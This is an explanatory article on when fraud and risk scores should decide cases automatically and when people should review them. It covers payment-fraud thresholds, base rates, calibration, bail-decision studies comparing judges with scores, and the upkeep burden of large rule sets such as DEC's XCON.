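# Automation versus human review in high-stakes risk decisions

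## How a risk score becomes a decision

A risk score is a number from a model or formula that estimates how likely a case is to be fraudulent or harmful. Banks score payments for fraud, benefit agencies score claims, and child protection services score reports about families. Someone has to decide which actions follow automatically from the score and which wait for a person, and there is no settled view on where to draw that line. Payment fraud is the clearest example of how this works, because a payment passes through few steps and most of what is at stake can be measured in money.

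### One transfer, from score to screen

Suppose a customer of a UK bank uses her phone to send £950 to an account she has never paid before. The sum is typical of fraud. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, lists 486,050 payments that victims made to scammers in 2025 over Faster Payments, the UK's real-time transfer system. They totalled £460.9 million, or about £950 each. Money sent this way normally arrives within seconds, so a bank that wants to stop the transfer has to do so before the money leaves.

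The bank's software first collects facts about the payment, such as the amount, the customer's past behaviour and whatever it can find out about the recipient. In Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, the paying bank receives some of these facts from a central directory before each transfer. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simulating Pix fraud, lists them: the type and age of the receiving account, the payments it has settled in the past 90 days and 12 months, fraud markers from other institutions, and any open reports. A model trained on past payments turns facts like these into a score, usually between 0 and 1.

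The bank then compares the score with a threshold, and a score at or above it triggers a set action. The bank can pass the payment, block it, or place a temporary hold on it. Passing a payment on an instant system is final, whereas a hold can be lifted and should last only until someone has looked at the case. Many banks also have a rule set, a collection of if-then conditions that turn scores and facts into actions, such as holding any first payment above £5,000 to an account less than a week old. In card payments, the rules and the model sit in separate layers, and the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five. Checks at the terminal and blocking rules run within milliseconds, before the card issuer authorises the payment. Scoring rules and a trained model run just afterwards and can block the card against further fraud, and human investigators come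 last.

If the £950 transfer scores high enough for a hold, it becomes an alert, a case flagged for a person to examine within a limited time. The expiry default is what happens to a held case if nobody decides it before the hold runs out. On Pix, the bank has 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, and the default is that the payment goes through. UK banks have far longer. They must normally execute a payment by the end of the next business day, and since October 2024 they may add up to 72 hours where they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by a third party, according to DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024). The extra time is for making enquiries with the customer or someone else relevant, and Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) adds that the delay must be no longer than necessary.

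The alert then goes to an analyst (also called a reviewer), who examines it and makes a decision. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), which presents a synthetic dataset for studying how fraud models and analysts share work, describes the usual arrangement. The model scores a batch of cases, the system flags a fraction with the highest scores and assigns them to analysts at random, and the analysts make the final decision. The remaining cases go through automatically. In some systems, the analyst sees the score next to the facts of the case. A decision that goes against what the score or rule recommends is called an override.

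Review capacity is the number of alerts analysts can examine properly in the time allowed. Alves and colleagues set it separately for each batch of cases, because a workload that is manageable over a month can still exceed what the team can handle on some days.

### Why most alerts are false alarms

Fraud is rare, and its rarity adds more cases to the review queue than any flaw in the model does. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. If the base rate is 0.1%, then 1,000 of every 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent. A model that catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the other payments would flag 800 fraudulent payments and 9,990 legitimate ones.

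| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

The 9,990 legitimate payments that the model flags are false positives, and the 200 frauds that it lets through are false negatives. Only 800 of the 10,790 alerts, or 7.4%, are fraud, so an analyst would review about twelve legitimate payments for each fraudulent one. The model classifies 99% of all payments correctly, but a model that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate, which is one reason overall accuracy is a poor guide here. For half the alerts to be fraud without the model catching less of it, the bank would have to cut the share of legitimate payments it flags from 1% to 0.08%.

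Real base rates are lower still. Pay.UK's *Annual summary of payment statistics 2025* (2026) gives a total of about 5.55 billion Faster Payments in 2025. The 486,050 scam payments in UK Finance's count were 0.009% of that total, or roughly one payment in 11,400. At that base rate, the same model would raise some 10,070 alerts per million payments, of which about 70, or 0.7%, would be real frauds. The whole system carries about 15 million payments on an average day, so a 1% error rate would mean around 150,000 false alerts daily.

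The UK figure counts only scams in which the victim made the payment and someone lost money. It excludes transfers by thieves who had broken into an account and attempts that banks stopped, so the share of fraud among attempted payments is higher. Figures from elsewhere are still of a similar order. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, found that about 0.003% of credit transfers and 0.014% of card payments in the European Economic Area were fraudulent, by number, in the second half of 2024. On Pix, customers contest 0.030% of transactions and institutions accept 0.0056% as fraud, according to the central bank data that Zeimarani and colleagues use. An example with a base rate of 0.1% therefore makes the model look better than it would at these rates.

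### Where to put the threshold

A lower threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest customers. The standard way to weigh missed fraud against stopped customers is to give each error a cost and pick the action with the lower expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this method for such decisions in general.

Start with only two actions, pass and block. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, F the cost of a false positive and M the cost of a false negative, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking does harm only if the payment is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Passing does harm only if the payment is fraudulent, so its expected cost is p × M. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

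**block when p > F / (F + M)**

If a wrongful block costs £100 and a missed fraud £2,000, the threshold for blocking a payment is a fraud probability of 100 / 2,100, or 4.8%. A payment with a 3% chance of fraud should pass, because blocking it has an expected cost of £97, against £60 for letting it through. At 10%, blocking has an expected cost of £90 and letting it through £200, so the bank should block the payment even though there is a 90% chance it is honest. Elkan likewise notes that it can be rational to refuse a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

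Suppose the bank had no analysts and had to treat all 10,790 alerts in the table alike. Under the formula, passing them would cost 800 × £2,000, or £1.6 million, and blocking them would cost 9,990 × £100, or £999,000. The bank would therefore save money by blocking them all, even though more than nine in ten of those customers had done nothing wrong. If fraud were only as common as the UK's recorded base rate, the same model and costs would favour passing the alerts, which would cost about £140,000, compared with about £1 million for blocking them.

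A single threshold also works poorly when payment amounts differ. In Elkan's example, refusing a legitimate card payment costs the bank $20 by annoying the customer, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. One threshold for both would refuse too many small payments or approve too many large ones.

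The costs are the least certain part of the calculation. Zeimarani and colleagues explicitly assume that the harm of a wrongful block is 50 reais plus 2% of the amount. Costs need not be money, as Elkan notes, but someone still has to place them on one scale, and the harm to a family under investigation or a claimant without rent money is much harder to place there than the harm of a late transfer.

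Some teams choose a threshold by fixing an error rate instead of stating how bad each kind of error is. Alves and colleagues, using data on applications to open bank accounts, chose the threshold that wrongly flags 5% of legitimate applicants. That threshold was a score of 0.051, at which the model caught 57.9% of the fraud. This method still implies a relative weight for the two kinds of error. If the scores are true probabilities, a threshold of 0.051 is right only for a bank that considers a missed fraud about 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

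The two-action formula also leaves out a third action, the hold. Including it changes the calculation, and the case for automating one reversible action depends on that change.

### When a score is a probability

The formula needs p to be a real probability, and many scores are not. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) defines a model as calibrated when roughly a fraction p of the cases it gives a probability p turn out to be positive. If a calibrated model scores a group of payments at 0.05, about one in twenty of them is fraud. A model can rank every fraudulent payment above every honest one and still give them the wrong probabilities. Correct ranking is enough for a bank that wants its analysts to start with the 500 most suspicious cases, but a bank that blocks payments on the score alone, at a threshold of 4.8%, needs accurate probabilities.

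Rebalancing the training data is a common cause of poor calibration. Because fraud is so rare, developers often discard legitimate cases, or duplicate or invent fraudulent ones, and the trained model then overestimates the probability of fraud. Elkan derives a correction, which assumes that only the base rate differs between the training data and real life. For example, a model trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments might score a payment at 0.90, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the real base rate is 0.1%, the odds before scoring are 1 to 999 instead of even, so the true odds for that payment are 9 to 999 and the true probability is about 0.9%. A threshold of 0.048 on the true probability therefore corresponds to a raw score of about 0.98. A bank that blocked every payment with a raw score above 0.048 would refuse customers almost indiscriminately.

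Experiments support this, though the size of the effect depends on the method. Liu trained two kinds of model on five public datasets and measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Discarding common cases until the classes were equal raised the gap from 0.052 to 0.186. Adding synthetic rare cases, a method known as SMOTE, raised it only to 0.061. Refitting the SMOTE models' scores on held-out data reduced the gap to 0.021, with almost no loss of ranking ability. None of the five datasets contained payments, and even the most imbalanced had one rare case for every 70 common ones, so the results are weak evidence of how large the problem is at one in 11,400.

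Rebalancing may not be worthwhile. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, describes a 2022 study by Goorbergh and colleagues in which rebalanced logistic regression models strongly overestimated the probability of the rare class. In that study, rebalancing improved the trade-off between the two kinds of error only as much as moving the threshold did. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review reported any measure of calibration.

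*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) points out that investigators, like automated systems, may treat a score as the true likelihood of crime. An investigator who sees a score of 0.90 has no obvious way of knowing that the true likelihood is 0.9%.

### Four answers and what divides them

People can rely on a risk score too much or too little. Automation bias is following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. An analyst makes an error of commission by refusing an honest customer because the score is high, despite proof of honesty in the file, and an error of omission by overlooking a plain fraud because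 no alert appeared. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues note that a person free of automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms, so correcting automation bias need not cause algorithm aversion.

There are four main approaches to what the machine may do on the score alone. The first is to automate the decision, on the grounds that a calibrated probability and explicit costs already determine the best action. The second is to write more detailed rules that prescribe a response to each combination of score and circumstances. The third is to use the score only to choose which cases analysts see, and leave the judgement to them. The fourth is to automate only the temporary hold, which is reversible, and leave everything after it to analysts.

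Much of the disagreement is about facts. One is whether a hold harms an honest customer or someone waiting for a benefit payment. Another is whether reviewers correct the score or mostly follow it. If they mostly follow it, a bank is paying for human judgement but getting much the same decisions as it would from automation. It is also disputed whether, with fraud this rare, there are enough analysts to read the alerts before the holds run out. The law may also reserve some decisions to a person, however good the score is.

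## The case for letting the score decide

When the formula already gives the action with the lowest expected cost, sending the case to an analyst helps only if the analyst knows something the score leaves out and uses it well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, represents a score as f(X), a function of recorded facts, and a person's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U stands for relevant facts missing from the record, such as a defendant's remorse, and ε for noise, such as the judge's tiredness. Someone who wants the score to decide can accept that U exists and still argue that, for most reviewers, the noise does more harm than the extra facts do good.

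### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared two methods of prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In the clinical method, an expert thinks a case over, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In the statistical or mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the data into a prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies that had tried both methods and concluded that the mechanical method was "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one.

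*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a later meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the 136 studies, depending on the analysis, or about 64 studies at the upper end. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a summary in which experts did better in no more than 5% of the studies, or about seven. Even using the 47% figure, nearly half the studies were close to a tie. Ties also favour automation, because applying a formula to one more case costs almost nothing and an expert's time is expensive.

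These studies dealt with human health and behaviour, so they are indirect evidence about payments. A formula can also beat experts without being very accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a case with the bad outcome scores higher than a case without it, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, which found values from 0.64 to 0.73.

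A well-known experiment suggested that even untrained people could match such a score. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score. But they were told after each answer whether they had been right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this feedback probably explains the result, since people did considerably worse without it in later experiments. Fraud analysts work in conditions closer to those later experiments, because an analyst who refuses a payment may never learn whether it was legitimate.

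### Inconsistency between judges

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is about noise in the sense of unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same, as when two judges treat the same case differently, or one judge treats it differently on two days. If two analysts reach opposite decisions about identical payments, at least one is wrong. A fixed formula avoids this kind of error because it always gives the same score to the same facts, though it may have other faults.

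This kind of variation is easy to find in courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges who received their cases at random. They also cite evidence that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy, deciding as though a run of similar rulings meant the next one should go the other way.

Some of the variation between judges reflects disagreement about how bad each kind of mistake is. A lenient judge may predict risk as well as a strict one but object more to jailing a harmless person. Even if each judge reasons consistently, the defendant's fate still depends on which one hears the case. A bank or agency that sets a single threshold has to decide once, for everyone, how to weigh the two kinds of mistake, and can then defend or revise that decision.

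### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known test of a score against working judges is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which studied bail decisions in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or to jail until trial. These judges were legally required to decide on predicted misconduct alone, and the researchers measured misconduct mainly as failure to appear in court. They trained a model built from a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and asked what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release.

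That is hard to answer because outcomes are visible only for cases that somebody let through, which is known as the selective labels problem. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have skipped court, and a bank cannot easily find out whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent.

The obvious fix is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts, but this can make a model look safer than it is. Judges may jail people for reasons missing from the record, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Those defendants would then be more dangerous than released ones with the same recorded facts, so the assumption would understate the risk of a model that releases them.

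Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this by using the random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Random assignment makes the two groups of 100 alike on average. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the ten the model rates riskiest as if they had been jailed, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. They know how all 80 behaved because the lenient judge released them. This works only for defendants whom some judge was willing to release. For the rest, the researchers simulated outcomes under several assumptions about how much the judges had seen that was missing from the data.

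The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as defendants with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than the next-riskiest people. The judges also put too much weight on the current charge, so they were too lenient with high-risk people accused of minor crimes and too harsh with low-risk people accused of serious ones. In the simulations, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

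The researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behavior, and it also outperformed the judges. Such a model copies the judges' usual response to a set of facts, including their mistaken habits, but leaves out the variation in how they decide similar cases. Its advantage suggests that some of what the judges added to the recorded facts was noise.

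The gains still come from a simulation, and they depend partly on what the judges wanted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 reanalysis of the same data by Ashesh Rambachan, who made weaker assumptions about the judges' aims. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing those judges' mistaken decisions with a model's gave better results than leaving every decision to people. Whether automating every decision was better depended on how much weight policymakers gave each aim.

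### Judges who override the score

New York's judges did not see the model's predictions, so the study does not show whether people and a score do better together. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who did see a score. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a written report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

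A judge may override a score because she predicts differently or because she prefers to release more people, and only the first says anything about skill. The researchers separated the two by comparing each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. If M is the misconduct rate among the defendants a judge released, and S is the rate the score would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants in order of risk, then the effect of her discretion is:

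**effect of discretion = M − S**

A positive effect means that the judge did worse than the score. For example, the researchers estimated that if the court released only the defendants whom the score recommended releasing, just over 80% of the total, the misconduct rate would be 13.8%. If a judge released the same share of defendants and their misconduct rate was 17%, her effect would be 3.2 percentage points.

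Estimating S again meant dealing with selective labels. For each score cutoff, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate for defendants below it against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. Many judges released nearly everyone in the low-risk groups, so the extension was usually short.

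By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the score and 10% did better. Discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The comparison with the score is the firmer of the two. Its share of 90% has a standard error of 6 points and stayed at 87% or higher when the researchers replaced part of the extrapolation with worst-case and best-case bounds. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points. It also implies, oddly, that judges who detained 17% of defendants released a riskier group than if they had released everyone. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people they released, against an estimated 14.7% for all defendants, but the 14.7% has a standard error of 1 point.

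For an agency that employs reviewers, the 10% of judges who beat the score may matter more than the average. Angelova and colleagues found that these judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Experience, gender and political affiliation did not predict which judges beat the score, although former police officers were less likely to do so. The stronger judges differed in their use of facts outside the score. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

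An agency could therefore let the score decide by default and allow overrides only by people with a record of beating it. Judges' skill did persist, since a judge who did one percentage point worse than the score in the first half of her cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. But with around 600 cases per judge, most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to identify the good judges reliably. A fraud analyst may decide that many alerts in a few weeks, so a bank could measure its analysts more precisely if it learned how their cases turned out.

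These judges also had little chance to learn anything new, because they generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. An analyst who only reads a screen is in much the same position, but one who phones the customer may learn something that wasn't in any score.

### A trial that the score lost

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had the opposite result. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first hearings at which a judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge received a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history.

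The random split also gets around the problem of selective labels. A decision is wrong if it releases someone who then commits misconduct, or if it imposes cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it. Only the first kind of error can be observed. The number of people wrongly given cash bail equals the number who would have behaved well without it minus the number who were released and did behave well. The first number is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same on average in both halves, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other. They can therefore tell which half had more errors without knowing the total in either.

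Showing the judge the score raised the judge's agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 percentage points and did not significantly change the error rate. The score alone tended to do worse than the judge. It was significantly worse at predicting failure to appear and new violent crime, and it recommended cash bail for more people who would have behaved well. A large language model tested in the same 2024 analysis also did worse than the judge, but that is poor evidence about 2026 models.

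The threshold probably explains part of the difference between the Wisconsin trial and the mid-Atlantic study. In Wisconsin, a separate formula turns the scores into recommendations, taking account of the county's resources and tolerance of risk. In the cases where the judge did not see the score, the recommendations would have imposed cash bail on 36.5% of people, while the judge imposed it on 25.2%. Angelova and colleagues compared judge and score at the same release rate, which removes any difference in strictness. The Wisconsin trial tested the score together with its threshold, which is what an agency would adopt if it automated the decision. A score that ranks people better than a judge can still lead to worse decisions if its threshold is badly set.

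The wider literature comparing people with scores is also mixed, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who note that results may depend on the particular score. The case for automation is therefore strongest where an agency has tested its own score against its own reviewers, at the threshold it uses.

### Payments that cannot wait

Machines are the only realistic way to screen most payments. Instant payments leave no time for a person to check them, and spending even one minute on each of the UK's roughly 15 million daily Faster Payments would take about 36,000 people working seven-hour shifts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022), written partly by researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, uses the running example of an online merchant whose analysts see only a small share of purchases, such as the most difficult 5%.

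Every bank that scores payments already lets the score decide in the great majority of cases, because passing a low-scoring payment without review is also a decision. People who favour human review generally accept this and are arguing about the small share of payments with high scores.

Speed is a weaker argument for automating decisions on high-scoring payments, because banks can hold them long enough for a person to look, for up to 72 hours in the UK and up to an hour on Pix. The case for fully automating these decisions has to rest on the evidence about accuracy or on a shortage of analysts.

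### Whether the score predicts the right thing

A model learns to predict whatever its developers recorded, which may differ from what they care about. Court scores usually predict rearrest or reconviction. Many crimes never reach the police, and the number that do depends partly on how many officers patrol an area. A score trained on arrests can therefore rate people as riskier because the police watch them more closely. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more trust in outcomes that do not depend on policing, such as failure to appear in court.

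Payment data have a similar problem. Pix customers contest about five times as many transactions as institutions accept as fraud, so a model trained on complaints would learn from quite different payments than one trained on accepted cases. Neither set includes fraud that victims never noticed or were too embarrassed to report.

Defenders of the score can answer that reviewers learn from the same flawed records, and that an agency can correct a model's target more easily than a whole team's habits. They can also check whether a result depends on the target. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis using only missed court dates, only new arrests and only violent arrests, and got similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost, 91% of judges did worse than the score. These results suggest that the choice among those outcomes matters little, but every version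 that counts new arrests is still affected by any flaws in arrests as a measure of crime.

### Aims and facts outside the score

Reviewers may also have aims other than prediction. If a judge releases a risky defendant out of mercy, the decision looks like a mistake to a researcher who counts only crimes. Bail suits comparisons between judges and scores because the law narrows the judge's aims. Sentencing is harder to compare this way because judges also consider punishment, deterrence and the offender's circumstances.

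Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a study by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that judges responded to the scores but were lenient with young defendants with high scores, and used the scores less over time. The public safety gains the designers expected did not appear. Simulations suggested that following the scores strictly would have reduced imprisonment, but with slightly more reoffending and relatively longer sentences for the young. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, and many people also consider it a reason for mercy. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that the choice of which outcome to predict is a value judgement, and so is the choice to predict at all.

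The reply is to include the other aims in the weight given to each type of error. If an agency thinks it worse to wrongly cut off a claimant with children, it can give false positives more weight in those cases and accept more fraud. This works when people can state the aim in advance and agree on how much it matters. Payment fraud comes fairly close to meeting those conditions, since the main aims are preventing losses and sparing honest customers trouble. The approach works much less well for sentencing or for removing a child from a family, where people disagree about what the decision is for.

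*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives further reasons to keep human discretion. People may regard a human decision as more legitimate, and the data may contain an error or miss something unusual. Meehl himself recognised the last problem. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

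People tend to see too many cases as "broken leg" exceptions that justify overriding the score. The mid-Atlantic judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, and most of the judges did worse as a result. Supporters of automation can accept overrides for a short list of verifiable facts, such as a mistaken identity or a payment that the bank has already confirmed with the customer. Better predictions do not resolve the separate question of legitimacy for someone who thinks that a person should decide.

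### Fraudsters who adapt

Defendants awaiting trial have little opportunity to study a risk score and change their records to suit it, but fraudsters can send small test payments, see which ones go through and adjust. Leitão and colleagues list such responses among the reasons a system that works well at first can deteriorate. A fixed model's consistency is an advantage over judges, but it is a weakness against fraudsters because the same test always gets the same answer. The court studies provide no evidence of how well a score holds up against people who adapt in this way.

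A bank can retrain its model, but a new type of fraud may produce only a few examples at first. Leitão and colleagues point out that people can learn quickly from a few cases and can use information that is hard to put into data. That is a good reason to employ analysts, but not necessarily to have them decide each payment. They could instead study samples of recent fraud and use what they learn to update the model.

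Retraining also brings back the selective labels problem. If the bank blocks every payment above the threshold, it gets no new outcomes for those payments. One remedy is to let a small random share of them through. In the earlier example of a million payments and 10,790 alerts, passing 1% of the alerts at random would release about 108 payments, including eight frauds that the bank could have stopped. At £2,000 for each missed fraud and £100 for each wrongful block, the frauds would cost £16,000, and the bank would save £10,000 by not blocking the 100 honest customers. It would therefore pay a net £6,000 to find out how often its blocks are wrong.

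## The case for more detailed rules, and why they become unmanageable

When a bank discovers a new scam, an analyst can write a rule against it the same day. Retraining the bank's model takes longer because the model needs confirmed examples, and the bank may have only three. Suppose several customers report that callers posing as tax officials told them to pay into accounts at one small payment firm. The analyst writes a rule that holds every first payment above £500 to that firm, tests it on last month's payments to see how many honest customers it would have stopped, and switches it on that day. She switches it off when the fraudsters move elsewhere.

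A rule also serves as the explanation for the decision it triggers. If a bank holds a payment because it was the customer's first to that recipient, exceeded £5,000 and went to an account less than a week old, the customer can dispute any of those facts. A score of 0.83 doesn't give her specific facts to dispute. If the bank records which rule fired and keeps old versions of its rules, an auditor can reapply them to the payment a year later and get the same result. Banks can keep records of a model too, but judging whether its workings were sensible takes statistical training, whereas most people can form a view on a £5,000 limit.

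A rule, like a score, treats two customers with the same facts the same way, whichever analyst is on shift. This consistency also means that a bad rule repeats its error for everyone it covers. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, averaged claimants' wages over a quarter and accused many honest people of fraud.

The argument for more detailed rules is that a single threshold ignores distinctions any experienced analyst would draw. An analyst would treat a first payment of £6,000 by a building firm differently from the same payment by a pensioner who has never sent more than £200. If she can explain the difference, the bank can write it as a rule and apply it to every payment without paying her to review each one.

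### How exceptions multiply

Take the rule above, which holds any first payment over £5,000 to an account less than a week old. Business customers, who often pay new suppliers, soon complain, and the bank raises their limit to £25,000. Fraudsters who open business accounts also get the higher limit, so the bank lowers it back to £5,000 for business accounts less than six months old. Other fraudsters split £8,000 between two new recipients, so the bank starts adding up each customer's payments over 24 hours.

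Then customers who send money to family abroad exceed the daily total every month, so the bank shows them a warning instead of holding payments to certain countries. Finally, the bank decides to phone any customer who has lost money to a scam before, and to wait 30 days before placing another hold on any customer whose last hold was a mistake.

Each change responds to a real complaint or loss. Together they turn a rule with three conditions and one action into a rule set with ten conditions and three actions (hold, warn and phone). They also create cases nobody has considered. Suppose a customer lost money to a scam last year, had a payment held by mistake last week, and now sends £6,000 abroad to a new recipient. The bank phones her, shows her a warning or lets the payment through, depending on which exception takes precedence.

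The usual remedy is to rank the rules. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes systems in which several rules may fire on one payment, and the one with the highest priority determines the action. One online merchant in the study had 30 rules that accepted a payment, 89 that sent it to an analyst and 79 that declined it, spread over nine priority levels. Ranking ensures a single action for each payment, but somebody still has to decide the order, and the order that suits most payments may be wrong for the customer who is both a past victim and the subject of a recent false alarm.

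### Too many combinations to test

Two more conditions would bring the example to twelve. If each has a yes/no answer, the number of possible combinations is:

**2¹² = 4,096**

Suppose the bank receives 100,000 alerts a year and 1% of them are fraud. An average combination then has 24 alerts and 0.24 frauds a year. With the costs used earlier, £100 for a wrongful block and £2,000 for a missed fraud, the bank should block a group of payments if more than 4.8% of them are fraudulent. One fraud among 24 alerts is 4.2%, and two are 8.3%, so a single case can change whether the bank blocks the whole combination.

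Chance alone would produce many wrong decisions. Even if fraud were equally common in every combination, about 3,200 of the 4,096 would have no fraud in a given year, and about 100 would have two or more cases. A bank that followed its data would block payments in those 100 combinations, although 99% of the payments in them would be honest in the long run.

Waiting for more data does not help much. To be 95% confident that the fraud rate in a combination is below the 4.8% threshold, the bank would need to see about 60 alerts in a row with no fraud, which would take two and a half years. Even if the true rate is 1%, there is a nearly even chance that at least one fraud turns up in that time and prolongs the wait. By then the fraudsters will probably have changed their methods.

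Defenders of rules can fairly reply that nobody writes 4,096 of them. Real alerts cluster in a few common combinations, and a rule that mentions only three of the twelve conditions covers an eighth of all combinations. On average, such a rule would apply to 12,500 alerts and 125 frauds a year, which is plenty to test it.

The trouble with broad rules is that they overlap. Two three-condition rules with no condition in common both fire on about 1,560 alerts a year, including 16 frauds. If one rule prescribes a hold and the other a warning, the bank has to settle that overlap separately, with far less data than it had for either rule. The number of possible overlaps also grows much faster than the number of rules. With n rules, the number of pairs is:

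**n(n − 1) / 2**

Two hundred rules therefore make 19,900 pairs, and the next rule adds 200 more. At five minutes a pair, checking them all would take one person about a working year. Some pairs never fire together and some prescribe the same action, but among the merchant's 198 rules, about 12,000 pairs prescribe different actions. Software can find the pairs that fire on the same payments, but a person must decide which action those payments should get.

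### Thousands of rules at Digital Equipment Corporation

In the 1980s, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) learned how much work such upkeep takes. Its program XCON checked customers' orders for missing or incompatible parts and worked out where each component should go in the cabinet. *R1 And Beyond*, an account of DEC's experience by Polit, one of its employees, says that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University delivered the program in 1980 with about 750 rules. It had about 1,000 a year later and 2,500 by the mid-1980s. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is some 3,100 changed rules a year, or about twelve every working day.

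Soloway and colleagues called XCON's performance satisfactory but said the problem was that it was becoming harder to change. That difficulty led DEC to develop a new programming language for XCON's successor. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, attributed the difficulty partly to programmers usually leaving a rule's function in the system unclear, which made the rule hard for later programmers to understand or modify. A bank faces the same problem when an analyst finds an exception for one postcode and nobody remembers which fraud it was meant to stop.

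The upkeep also needed specialists. DEC's engineers needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take over maintenance. The company later trained people through a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, wrote that the product knowledge became too complex for one person to maintain, so DEC split the rules into modules and let its staff specialise. Their employer, AT&T, sold some products that changed almost as fast as DEC's, so they kept the facts about each product in one place, in a language that automatically detected many contradictions.

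Fraud rule sets usually have hundreds of rules, while XCON had thousands, so the comparison exaggerates the burden in that respect. But fraud is harder in other ways. An automatic check can detect that two parts don't fit, but not that a declined payment was honest. DEC's rules also changed because it released new products, whereas fraud rules go out of date because someone is trying to defeat them.

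### Removing rules that no longer help

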